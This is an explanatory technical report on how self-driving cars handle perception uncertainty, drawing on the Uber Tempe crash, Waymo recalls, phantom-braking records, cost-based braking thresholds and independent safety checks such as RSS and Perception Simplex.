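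The one-second check was meant to confirm a hazard over time, as a tracker does. But it began only when the collision was imminent, after the software had discarded most of the evidence from the preceding four seconds. If the software had been building its belief since the first detection, it would not have needed an extra second to confirm the hazard.

### The operator and the company

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road and the driving system as the probable cause, rather than either software fault. It attributed that failure to distraction by her phone, which was streaming a television show. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and up again about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time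 to avoid the pedestrian or reduce the impact.

It also found that Uber had contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and too little protection against complacency. In autumn 2017 the company had gone from two operators per car to one. It had cameras that showed where operators were looking but seldom reviewed the recordings. (The other contributing factors were the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.)

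Uber had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming perfect sensors. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three.

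The NTSB criticised Uber for failing to manage the known limits of its classification and path prediction, and for the rule against braking when a crash was unavoidable. These criticisms matter more to someone designing a driverless car than the finding about the operator's phone, because a driverless car has no operator who could look up in time.

### An officer hidden by traffic

A car can also lose an instruction when the person who gave it disappears from view. On 19 November 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. One, 26E087, concerns intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, apparently the whole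 fleet.

TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* gives the most detailed press account of the filing. On 8 May 2026, an officer signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it stopped at the line. Cross traffic then hid the officer from the car's sensors. When the intersection appeared clear, the car drove in and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. Waymo began sending out a software update in mid-September and finished on 6 November.

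*NHTSA SGO crash report*, republished by Platform Aeronaut, probably describes the same event, though the exact day is blacked out. It covers a Waymo collision in Austin, Texas, in May 2026, at an intersection where police were directing traffic. The car stopped, then entered at low speed "after cross traffic cleared". No injuries were reported.

TecnoAndroid concludes that the car kept no memory of the officer's gesture. But the software may instead have kept the instruction and treated the empty intersection as permission to go, which would also fit the reported events. The two faults would need different repairs, but either would break the rule that an instruction should lapse only on evidence that it has ended, such as the officer waving the car through.

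The wait gave the car little evidence that the stop order had ended. Suppose orders of this kind last 30 seconds on average and are equally likely to end at any moment. After three seconds without a view of the officer, the probability that the order still holds is e^(−3/30), or 0.90. Suppose also that a gap in the cross traffic appears 90% of the time when the order has ended, and 50% of the time while it still holds, since officers leave gaps between streams of traffic. Seeing a gap then lowers the probability that the order still holds only to 0.84. These figures are invented, but a gap would have to be far stronger evidence to justify driving in.

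Waymo had already recalled cars because they stopped obeying another instruction too early. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some cars that had stopped, or were stopping, for a school bus drove on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo's description of the defect mentions features that keep its cars from blocking priority vehicles, so a sensible reason to move may have overridden the instruction to stay stopped. The Straits Times reported that NHTSA opened a further inquiry in November 2026, and that most of the violations had happened after Waymo said the update meant to fix the problem was in place.

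Evidence that an instruction has ended can be wrong. According to the NTSB, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus on 12 January 2026 and asked a remote assistance worker whether the bus's signals were active. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. The car should have raised its probability that the bus had finished loading in proportion to how often such answers are right, then lowered it again because of the extended stop arms.

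### The cost of remembering too long

Keeping every track and instruction indefinitely would cause other failures. If a tracker waits for fifty misses instead of five before deleting a track, a false object lasts 5 seconds at ten frames a second. A car at 15 m/s would drive 75 metres in that time and might brake for a nonexistent pedestrian.

Information about a moving object also becomes less useful as it ages. A pedestrian who walks at 1.4 m/s could be anywhere within about 4 metres of the last sighting after three seconds, and within 14 metres after ten. The software should widen the area where the person might be to match. If it keeps the person fixed at the last known point, the car may yield to empty road and ignore the place where the person has gone.

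A tracker can also attach motion history to the wrong object. Suppose a pedestrian walks behind a parked van and the tracker matches the van's next detection to the pedestrian's track. If the van is assigned the pedestrian's sideways speed of 1.4 m/s, the software may brake because it predicts that the van will move into the car's lane. When a track's label changes from "pedestrian" to "vehicle", the software should check whether the new detection fits the track's predicted position and size. If it fits, the software should keep the history. Otherwise, it should open a new track for the van and maintain the pedestrian's track while the van hides them.

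The same balance applies to instructions and signs. Some commercial cars remember a sign after passing it, which can prolong the effect of a fake one. If an officer stops a car and then walks away while a bus blocks its view, a car that waits for a wave will never get one and may block an ambulance. A time limit is useful here if the car keeps obeying the order to stop after the limit expires but looks for better evidence, for instance by asking remote assistance or checking whether the traffic lights are back in control.

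## Choosing when and how hard to brake

Once the planner has estimated the probability that a stop sign is ahead, it must choose a deceleration. Braking in proportion to that probability fails even if the probability is accurate.

### Braking in proportion to the score

A car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), 40 metres from a stop line, needs a deceleration of 2.4 m/s² to stop there. If the planner multiplies that by a detector score of 0.6, the car brakes at only 1.45 m/s², crosses the line at about 32 km/h and stops 27 metres past it, probably on the far side of the junction. With a score of 0.9, it still crosses at 16 km/h. If there is no sign, a score of 0.6 makes the car slow from 50 to 32 km/h unnecessarily.

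The deceleration a car needs depends on its speed and distance from the line. A real sign requires 2.4 m/s² and a false one requires none, so 1.45 m/s² is wrong in both cases.

A real controller would recalculate the required braking as the car approaches the line, but this only partly helps. If it always applies 60% of the latest figure, the car is still travelling at 27 km/h five metres from the line, and the braking command then rises steeply. With brakes limited to 8 m/s², the car crosses the line at about 9 km/h, after braking much harder than if it had applied the full figure from the start.

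### Flicker around a threshold

If the car brakes only above a fixed threshold, a score close to that threshold can cross it many times. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the score is above it in six frames out of ten. If the planner reacts to every frame, the car brakes at 2.4 m/s² 60% of the time, an average of 1.45 m/s². Its brake lights flash on and off for the driver behind, and it again reaches the line at about 32 km/h.

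One remedy is hysteresis, which uses separate thresholds for starting and stopping. The car might start braking when the score rises above 0.7 and release the brakes only when the score falls below 0.4. Between those thresholds, it keeps braking if it was already braking and otherwise doesn't start. Another remedy is a confirmation time, which requires the score to stay above the threshold for a set period before the car reacts.

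Both remedies delay the braking. In the earlier example, where the score rose from 0.5 to 0.7 over 15 metres, waiting for the higher value took a full second. The next table shows how a confirmation time affects the car that is 40 metres from the line at 50 km/h.

| Confirmation time | Distance left | Deceleration needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 m | 2.4 m/s² |
| 0.3 s | 36 m | 2.7 m/s² |
| 0.5 s | 33 m | 2.9 m/s² |
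| 1.0 s | 26 m | 3.7 m/s² |
| 1.5 s | 19 m | 5.0 m/s² |

A delay in releasing the brakes usually does less harm than a delay in applying them. Half a second of unnecessary braking at 2.4 m/s² slows the car by about 4 km/h. An engineer can therefore make the car quick to start braking for a sign and slower to stop braking. Hysteresis and confirmation times only steady the decision, but the engineer still has to choose the thresholds.

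### Choosing the threshold from the costs

A threshold should depend on how bad each mistake would be. Let p be the belief that the sign is real, C_false the cost of braking for a sign that isn't there, and C_miss the cost of failing to brake for a real one. Braking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and driving on has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Braking is the better choice when its expected cost is lower, which means when

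p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. If another car is following closely, braking for nothing could cause a rear-end collision. Raising C_false from 1 to 50 to reflect this gives a threshold of 50/1,050, or 4.8%. At a belief of 2%, the planner would therefore brake on an empty road but not with a car close behind.

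This rule has the same form as Taylor and colleagues' rule for keeping a detection, with their λ equal to C_miss/C_false. Working backward from an existing threshold gives the relative costs it implies. Braking at a belief of 0.5 implies that a missed stop sign and a false alarm are equally bad, while braking at 0.7 implies that the false alarm is more than twice as bad.

A threshold of 0.1% is hard to use. If one place in a thousand has a stop sign, the belief is already 0.1% before the camera has seen anything, so the car would be on the verge of braking everywhere. Part of the problem is that the figure of 1,000 suits a collision better than a missed sign. If only one missed sign in 100 leads to a collision, C_miss is 10 and the threshold rises to 9.1%.

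Low thresholds also require more from the detector. If the detector's operating threshold is 0.5, the planner never receives the weak detections it would need to act on. The probabilities must also be accurate near 0.1%, which takes a lot of data to check. Even if 3,000 independent detections at that level were all false, the rate of correct detections could still be as high as 0.1%, at 95% confidence.

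The same method can determine how hard to brake. The engineer estimates the loss from each possible action with and without a sign, and the planner chooses the action with the lowest expected loss. The loss values here are invented.

| Action | Cost if the sign is real | Cost if there is no sign, road clear behind | Cost if there is no sign, car close behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
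| Ease off | 100 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Stop | 0 | 1 | 50 |

With a clear road behind, the car should ease off when its belief is between about 0.02% and 0.8%, and stop above that. With a car close behind, easing off is best from about 0.2% to 32%. Braking gets harder as the belief rises, but the consequences of each action determine where the car switches from one to the next. Easing off is useful at low beliefs because it has little downside and makes a later stop easier.

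### How long the car can wait

The car can gather more evidence about a possible sign while it still has room to stop. From 50 km/h, a stop at 3 m/s² takes 32 metres. A car 40 metres from the line can therefore travel another 8 metres, which takes a little over half a second, before braking at that rate. At ten frames a second, it gets five more frames, by which time the sign looks about 25% larger. If the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, less than 0.4 seconds remain for gathering evidence.

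The car can wait longer if it brakes harder. At 6 m/s² it stops in 16 metres, so it has 1.7 seconds before it must brake. But braking that hard is more dangerous if the sign is false, so C_false rises as the car waits.

Waiting for another look can reduce the expected cost. Suppose the belief that the sign is real is 10%, a car is close behind, C_false is 50 and C_miss is 1,000. Braking immediately has an expected cost of 0.9 × 50 = 45, and never braking has an expected cost of 100. Suppose the extra half second gives one better look, which detects a real sign 95% of the time and gives a false positive 5% of the time. The car brakes after a positive result, which raises the belief to 68%, and drives on after a negative one, which lowers it to 0.6%. The expected cost of waiting is then 7.25, with 5 from missed signs and 2.25 from false alarms.

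Waiting is worthwhile here because the new evidence can change the decision. If the later frames only repeat the earlier error, the belief stays at 10% and waiting has no benefit.

Planning over beliefs applies this reasoning to every step of the journey. The standard model is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the planner chooses each action based on its current belief and the evidence the action may provide. The planner can choose to slow gently rather than brake hard or maintain speed, because this leaves time for another look.

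With three actions and two possible reports per frame, five frames give 7,776 combinations for a single sign, so planners use shortcuts. Shah and colleagues built a planner that prepares commands for several possible futures, such as the car behind turning right or continuing straight. The first command has to be the same for all of them because it isn't yet clear which will happen, but later commands can differ.

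### The objection that the costs are guesses

Nobody can measure precisely how much worse a collision is than a false alarm. Some of the harm from a false alarm falls on people outside the car, such as a motorcyclist behind it, and how much weight to give that harm is partly an ethical question. If a collision is judged to be 100 times as bad as a false alarm instead of 1,000 times, the threshold for braking rises from 0.1% to 1%.

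This is a serious objection to treating the calculated threshold as exact, but not a reason to go back to 0.5, which also implies a ratio of costs. Uber's decision to suppress braking in Tempe likewise rested on a judgement about the cost of false alarms. Writing the costs down lets other people challenge them and lets an engineer vary them to see which decisions change. If the belief is 60%, the car should stop under either ratio, whereas at 0.5% the decision depends on which ratio is right.

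Records of phantom braking can replace some of the guesswork in estimating C_false. Based on these records, C_false appears to vary greatly with how hard the car brakes and who is nearby.

### Phantom braking in Teslas and robotaxis

The largest set of records comes from NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y. When the agency opened the case in February 2022, it had 354 complaints and estimated that 416,000 cars were affected (NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022)). By the time it closed the case on 29 June 2026, the figures were about 25,900 reports, nearly all from Tesla, and 695,000 cars (NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026)).

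Drivers typically reported losing 10 to 20 mph (16 to 32 km/h) in one to three seconds at highway speed, with no vehicle ahead in their lane. A loss of 15 mph in two seconds is a deceleration of 3.4 m/s². Many complaints described sunny weather with shadows on the road. Some of this behaviour in Tesla's data coincided with the company's switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021.

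NHTSA identified no collisions. Tesla released software updates aimed at the problem in February and March 2022, and reports later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in 2026 before the case closed. The agency closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low, but said this was not a finding that no defect exists.

Zero crashes in about 25,900 reports suggests a rate below roughly one per 8,600 events, if the reports are independent and drivers would have reported any crash. But drivers typically cancelled the braking by pressing the accelerator, and an empty robotaxi has nobody to do this.

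Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had a much worse record with a far smaller fleet. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) covers 258 vehicles and concludes that hard braking by Zoox's system contributed to four collisions. All four involved a vulnerable road user, and three caused injuries.

The chronology Zoox filed with its recall describes two of the collisions, both with a safety driver in the car. On 24 April 2024 in Las Vegas, the car braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it, and a motorcycle apparently accelerating to overtake hit it from behind. Four days later in San Francisco, a motorcycle riding between lanes came up quickly behind another Zoox car and crossed from the left to the right side of its lane. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked hard, and the motorcycle hit the car.

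Zoox told NHTSA that, in its preliminary view, neither problem was a defect or an unreasonable risk, because such situations were rare and their severity low. It filed the recall in March 2025 "in light of NHTSA's position", after it had updated the software. It reported no repeat of either problem after 28 April 2024. The crashes are a good reason to include traffic behind the car in C_false, as in the example with the threshold of 4.8%. They also show that a false prediction can be as dangerous as a false detection, since the cyclist in Las Vegas was real and the error was in the prediction.

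Hard braking can also injure people inside the car without a collision. TechCrunch obtained injury reports that employers had filed with the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). According to SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*, they include at least 24 injuries from sudden braking and swerving in Waymo and Zoox test cars in 2024 and 2025. Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries in 2025, largely from aggressive braking, according to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*. In one Phoenix case, a test driver missed over 150 days of work because the car had braked for no known reason.

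These injury figures are second-hand and incomplete, partly because OSHA requires employers to report only some injuries. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* says the hard braking was often for debris that didn't exist, but braking for a real hazard can cause the same injuries. The figures also don't include the distance driven, so we can't calculate an injury rate from them. Still, they show that C_false shouldn't be close to zero just because no car is behind.

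### Limiting the probability of a collision

A planner can limit the probability of a collision instead of assigning the collision a numerical penalty. Such a limit is called a chance constraint, and it might require at least a 95% probability of no collision at every step. Among the plans that meet the constraint, the planner picks the one that is fastest, smoothest or closest to the intended route.

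The cruise controller described earlier used a chance constraint in one dimension, where 95% confidence added 1.645 standard deviations to the gap. Shah and colleagues use a chance constraint in two dimensions. Their predictor describes another vehicle's future position by a mean and a covariance matrix, which gives the spread of likely positions in each direction. The planner draws an ellipse that contains the vehicle's centre with the chosen probability. If the spread is the same in all directions, the ellipse is a circle, and for 95% its radius is √(−2 ln(1 − 0.95)) = 2.45 standard deviations. The planner then enlarges the ellipse by the dimensions of both vehicles and keeps its own car's centre outside the enlarged ellipse.

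The car therefore needs to leave an extra 2.45 metres of clearance on every side of the other vehicle when the standard deviation is 1 metre, and an extra 4.9 metres when it is 2 metres. The car stays further away when the prediction is less certain, without any rule that links a confidence score to the brakes.

This region is larger than necessary, although Shah and colleagues describe it as the smallest that guarantees the chosen probability. When the car is at the edge of the region, a collision can happen only if the other vehicle is outside the ellipse on the side facing the car. The chance of being at least 2.45 standard deviations away in one direction is 0.7%. A planner set to allow a 5% risk at each step therefore allows at most 0.7% for each vehicle, and the car makes less progress than it could.

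A chance constraint also handles doubtful objects badly. Suppose the planner puts the probability of a pedestrian ahead at 4%. Driving straight at that spot has at most a 4% chance of a collision, so it satisfies a 95% constraint. Matching the cost rule would take a much stricter limit, perhaps 99.9%, but in dense traffic that may leave no acceptable path. Unlike the cost rule, a chance constraint also treats a light scrape and a fatal collision the same unless the engineer sets separate limits.

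### Passing class uncertainty to the planner

A chance constraint depends on the predictions having about the right spread. In a study published in February 2026, Shah and colleagues tested how that spread affects driving. They connected the same planner to HAICU, a predictor that can use class probabilities, and to Trajectron++, which can't. They trained both on the Perceptual Uncertainty in Prediction dataset, which contains real driving data with class probabilities for each road user. As a baseline, they used a third predictor that assumed constant velocity and a fixed uncertainty for every road user.

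The driving tests used the challenge scenarios from nuPlan, a planning benchmark. The simulation ran in closed loop, so the car's actions affected what happened next, and other road users reacted to the car. Shah and colleagues repeated the tests with predictions 3 seconds and 8 seconds ahead. The closed-loop score combines several measures of driving quality, and the ± figures are standard errors.

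| Measure | HAICU | Trajectron++ | Constant velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-loop score, 3 s | 0.72 ± 0.05 | 0.64 ± 0.04 | 0.70 ± 0.04 |
| Closed-loop score, 8 s | 0.79 ± 0.04 | 0.55 ± 0.06 | 0.72 ± 0.04 |
| Progress relative to an expert driver, 8 s | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| Time to collision, 8 s | 2.52 s | 1.19 s | 1.69 s |
| Average position error, best of five predictions, 8 s | 5.70 m | 4.71 m | 3.87 m |

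At 8 seconds, HAICU had a clearly higher driving score than Trajectron++, but it beat the constant-velocity baseline by only 0.07, not much more than the standard errors. HAICU also had the largest position errors, so its good score did not come from more accurate positions.

The study's main limitation is that nuPlan doesn't supply class uncertainty. HAICU therefore had no class probabilities to pass on in the driving tests, so the tests can't directly measure the benefit of passing them on. They compare two predictors that had learned from different inputs. On the dataset both predictors trained on, where HAICU did receive class probabilities, its average position error at 3 seconds was 0.63 metres, compared with 0.72 for Trajectron++. This is evidence that HAICU predicts better, but the study didn't test driving with those predictions.

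Shah and colleagues attribute HAICU's driving score to better calibration. They cite its lower negative log-likelihood, which penalises a predictor for giving low probability to what happened, and its less spread-out predictions. But narrower predictions aren't necessarily better calibrated. On nuPlan, HAICU and Trajectron++ had the same expected calibration error at 8 seconds, 0.13, and HAICU's was slightly worse at 3 seconds. The constant-velocity baseline also weakens this explanation, because it produced much better driving than Trajectron++ despite a negative log-likelihood of 1,720, against 3.29 for Trajectron++ and 1.95 for HAICU. Shah and colleagues suggest that much of nuPlan's traffic moves at nearly constant velocity, which would favour this baseline.

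They also tested the effect of the spread directly by multiplying every predicted covariance by a factor before passing it to the planner. A factor of 4 doubles the standard deviation, and a factor of 1/4 halves it.

| Covariance factor | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAICU score | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Trajectron++ score | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

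HAICU did best with its covariances cut to a third. Shah and colleagues take this as a sign that its predictions were too cautious. The oversized safety region could also have contributed, since smaller covariances shrink it. Reducing the covariance scaling factor from 1 to 1/4 raised progress from 0.60 to 0.70 but cut the time to collision from 3.19 to 2.27 seconds. Raising the factor to 5 also shortened the time to collision, to 2.04 seconds. Widening every uncertainty as a precaution may therefore slow the car without adding any safety margin.

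These differences are uncertain because the scores have standard errors of 0.03 to 0.06, and HAICU scored 0.73 with its covariances unchanged but 0.79 in the main test. Shah and colleagues don't explain this gap, which is larger than the improvement from scaling. Testing class uncertainty directly would require a benchmark that simulates it or a perception system that supplies it during the drive.

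### Checking whether the uncertainty matters

Uncertainty has a smaller role in SIGMA, a system Chen and colleagues proposed in October 2026. A low confidence score marks an object as possibly unknown, rather than triggering braking, and prompts a check of whether more information would improve the plan. The car can then query a larger vision-language model in the cloud.

For the check, SIGMA first plans a path around a cautious version of the scene. It then creates other plausible versions by moving the objects within their position uncertainty, plans a path for each, and calculates how much lower the planning costs are on average. If the cautious plan has a cost of 100 and three equally likely versions have costs of 100, 100 and 70, the expected reduction is 10%. SIGMA contacts the cloud only if the reduction outweighs the cost and delay of asking, and if the answer is expected to arrive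 before the car reaches the obstacle. The answer can be a suggestion to keep the lane or move left or right, but the onboard planner still controls the car.

The same check would be useful for a doubtful stop sign. Learning whether the sign is real matters a great deal if the junction is clear and the car is 35 metres away, but it won't change the next few seconds of driving if the car is already stopping behind a queue.

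Chen and colleagues tested SIGMA in the CARLA driving simulator. On a 110-metre route with four unknown objects, it contacted the cloud twice and finished in 22.4 seconds on average. A version that contacted the cloud every five seconds made four requests and took 24.1 seconds, and one that never contacted it took 25.9 seconds. At a crossroads with a moving unknown vehicle, SIGMA took 17.3 seconds, compared with 23.4 for the fixed-interval version. In another test with a single unknown object, SIGMA was slightly slower, taking 44.9 seconds compared with 44.0.

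These were slow drives, with target speeds of 3 and 6 m/s in the tests on the 110-metre route. At 13.9 m/s, the car would have less than half as much time to wait for the cloud. The calculation also varies the positions of objects, while the cloud model is mainly used to identify them. A traffic cone and a harmless plastic bag in the same place could need very different plans, and moving either one slightly in the simulation wouldn't show that difference.

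SIGMA's first step, which treats detections with confidence below 0.8 as possibly unknown, is another weakness. Chen and colleagues chose that threshold using one set of images. It caught 71% of the unknown objects in that set and 61% in a test set with different kinds of unknown objects. An unknown object that the detector labels as something familiar with confidence above 0.8 never prompts the check on its own.

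## Adding a safety check that does not need the classifier

If the detector misses a solid object, the planner receives no detection to act on, so no choice of penalties or thresholds will make the car brake. An independent check can brake for anything solid in the car's path without classifying it.

Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) argue in *Perception Simplex* that avoiding a collision requires no class labels. A car has to stay out of the occupied parts of the road, whether they contain vehicles, people or walls. For each obstacle, the check needs only its distance and a line on the road that the car must not cross. Height matters only if the car might fit underneath. Underestimating the distance makes the car brake early, but overestimating it may keep the car from stopping in time, so the check needs a firm limit on how far it can overestimate.

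Bansal and colleagues accept that labels help to predict movement. This is a large concession, because a lamp post and a pedestrian at the kerb take up similar space, but only the pedestrian can step into the road. The argument for a check that does not need the classifier is strongest for obstacles already in the way.

### Finding obstacles from geometry

A rotating lidar has a vertical stack of lasers, each pointing at a slightly different angle. On a flat road, each higher beam lands further away at ground level, whereas on an upright surface it lands higher up at almost the same distance.

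Depth Clustering, the algorithm that Bansal and colleagues use, works outward from the nearest point in each column, which it treats as road. It calculates the slope between neighbouring points and marks an obstacle where the slope changes by more than a threshold (10° in their tests). If one point is on the road 19 metres away and the next is at 20 metres and 0.4 metres higher, the slope is about 22°, so the second point belongs to an obstacle.

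Because the check uses geometry instead of a trained network, Bansal and colleagues could calculate which obstacles it is guaranteed to detect. The lidar beams spread out with distance, so the minimum height for guaranteed detection rises roughly linearly. Very thin objects can fall between beams, but with the lidar in their road data, an obstacle 75 metres away needs to be only about 17 cm wide to avoid this.

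Radar measures distance from the delay of a radio echo, and relative speed from the shift in its frequency. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), radar can track objects through rain, fog or dust that blocks cameras. But a radar that measures height poorly can fail to distinguish a stopped car from a sign above the road, since both are stationary.

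### How much distance the car needs

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) gives a check a rule for when to brake. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed it at Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, explains that RSS is less a method of driving than a set of conditions that software can check, so it can work alongside any planner. For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is:

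d = max{0, vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2b_f)}

- v is the speed of the car behind, and v_f is the speed of the car in front.
- ρ is the response time of the car behind.
- a is the most the car behind might accelerate during that time.
- b is the least it will brake afterwards.
- b_f is the hardest the car in front is expected to brake.

Suppose a car at 13.9 m/s (50 km/h) approaches a stationary obstacle, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s² and b = 4 m/s². During the response time, it covers 6.95 metres at its original speed, plus 0.25 metres from accelerating. It is then travelling at 14.9 m/s and needs 14.9²/8 = 27.75 metres to stop, for a total of about 35 metres. If the obstacle were a car moving at 13.9 m/s that could brake at up to 8 m/s², the last term would subtract 12 metres, leaving 23 metres.

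When the gap falls below d, the car has ρ seconds to respond and must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again. If several road users are nearby, the software calculates the highest safe acceleration for each and uses the lowest as its limit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following these rules in a single lane never hits the car in front, as long as the car in front doesn't reverse or brake harder than b_f. A higher b_f covers more cases but requires a longer gap, and with an infinite b_f the software would treat every moving car as stationary.

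### When the obstacle's position is uncertain

The formula assumes that the car has detected the obstacle and measured its distance and speed correctly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues first design their planner assuming a "utopic sensing state" that represents the world perfectly. They handle sensing errors separately, partly by requiring at least two independent subsystems that can detect any object.

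*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes an extension of RSS called perceptual uncertainty-aware RSS (PURSS). The perception system supplies a set of possible scenes and its confidence that the true scene is among them. The car may take only actions that RSS allows in every one of those scenes, so each permitted action is safe with at least that probability. Suppose the car in the example measures an obstacle at 38 metres, with a standard deviation of 2 metres. That is more than the required 35 metres, but at 95% confidence the obstacle could be as close as 34.7 metres, so the car must already respond. The confidence has to be calibrated, and the method can't help if the obstacle is missing from every scene in the set.

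*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) keeps probability distributions out of the equations because including them could lose much of the benefit of a formal proof. It instead treats uncertainty as the chance that the car has assumed the wrong operating conditions. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 3 m/s², the required distance rises from 35 to 44 metres, so a car that assumes a dry road begins braking 9 metres too late.

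*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026), a study of robots, models missed detections. It derives bounds on safe travel from the probability that a new measurement will reveal a hazard at a given position. If each measurement has a 70% chance of detecting the hazard, four independent measurements would all miss it only 0.8% of the time, though a car's successive frames are not independent.

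### Perception Simplex

Perception Simplex runs the lidar algorithm beside a complete driving system, in this case Apollo, and compares the obstacles each one detects. If Apollo has already reported an obstacle, the check leaves the driving to Apollo. If Apollo has missed one and the car could hit it within the time the car needs to stop, the check overrides Apollo's commands and brakes.

The guarantee holds only below a maximum speed:

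v_safe = √((bL)² + 2bD) − bL

Here b is the braking deceleration, L is the computing delay, and D is the stopping distance available. In the simulation, b was 7.5 m/s² and L was 0.01 seconds, which gave a speed of 17.71 m/s (64 km/h). From these values, D works out to about 21 metres. The simulated lidar had a range of 100 metres, but beyond D its beams were too far apart to guarantee detecting the 0.75-metre-high rear of a car.

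That speed depends on hard braking and almost no delay. With the response time, acceleration and braking from the RSS example, 21 metres is enough only up to about 10 m/s (37 km/h). A denser lidar would raise both figures.

Bansal and colleagues first tested the lidar algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's public driving data. Of 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk, the automated comparison counted 7,402 as detected. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand, attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to a single vehicle that the algorithm had split in two, and concluded that it had missed nothing. The result is encouraging, but they judged the doubtful cases themselves, and many of the obstacles were the same objects in successive frames. The test also counted only misses, so it gives no false-alarm rate.

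They then ran 2,400 simulations with a vehicle in the car's path, at starting speeds from 5 to 40 m/s and distances from 10 to 100 metres. In one configuration, they hid the vehicle from Apollo's output. Below 17.71 m/s, Perception Simplex had the same outcomes as a car that braked from the start of the run. Above that speed, it had more collisions.

The guarantee covers stationary obstacles and those moving away, but not a pedestrian crossing the road. The check can only brake, and it releases the brakes once the main system reports the obstacle, even if a collision follows. Bansal and colleagues defend this by arguing that hitting a deer, for example, may be safer than swerving into traffic.

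Under this rule, Perception Simplex would probably not have helped in Tempe. Bansal and colleagues list that crash among those that motivated their work, and write that perception ignored the pedestrian's existence. But according to the NTSB, Uber's system tracked her until impact and failed to predict her path. A check that looks only for missing objects would have found nothing missing. To cover that fault, the check would have to compare each obstacle's measured motion with the car's planned path.

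### Checks around end-to-end models

An end-to-end model makes such a check more useful but harder to connect, because the model may not produce a list of objects for comparison. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) tried one with TransFuser++, an end-to-end model that also outputs obstacles and lane boundaries. They simulated missed obstacles by replaying the driving commands the model had given on an empty road.

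With an obstacle in the car's lane, the car running the unprotected model crashed in all ten runs, and the cars with a lidar check never crashed. With a harmless obstacle in the next lane, a car with the original Perception Simplex finished one run in ten, because the check treated the obstacle as a threat. The new design used the model's lane boundaries to ease off for obstacles in the next lane and brake only for those in the car's own lane, and it finished seven runs in ten. Any run ended if emergency braking brought the car to a halt, so these figures count even a brief stop as a failure to finish.

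Using the lane boundaries makes the check less independent. Bansal and colleagues prove that the original guarantee still holds if lane detection works, but if lane detection and obstacle detection fail together, the new design can be riskier than the old one. Glare or dirt could affect both at once because they use the same sensor data, although the paper treats them as independent functions.

In a separate simulation, the check passed the missed obstacle's location to a conventional planner, which could then try to steer around it. The car finished 29 of 39 runs. TransFuser++ can't accept such information, so with that system the check could only slow or stop the car.

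Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a separate onboard layer that verifies the trajectories a generative model produces. The model represents objects and road layout explicitly, alongside its internal values, partly to make this checking possible. In August 2026, Waymo called the layer "non-negotiable" for driverless operation at scale. The layer tests each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a backstop if the path breaks a limit or risks a collision.

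Waymo's checking layer is not strictly independent, because it is also based on AI. In the 2025 design, the model that proposes trajectories also supplies signals for validating them. If that model misses an obstacle, the checking layer could approve a path through it unless it has another source of information. Waymo does not mention a separate obstacle detector like the one in Perception Simplex in either of its accounts.

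Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, said pure end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety bar at its scale, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Axios names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as developers of end-to-end systems. It also notes that the standards Waymo wants would favour its own head start, and that its experience doesn't settle the debate. Waymo has not published test results comparing its cars with and without the layer.

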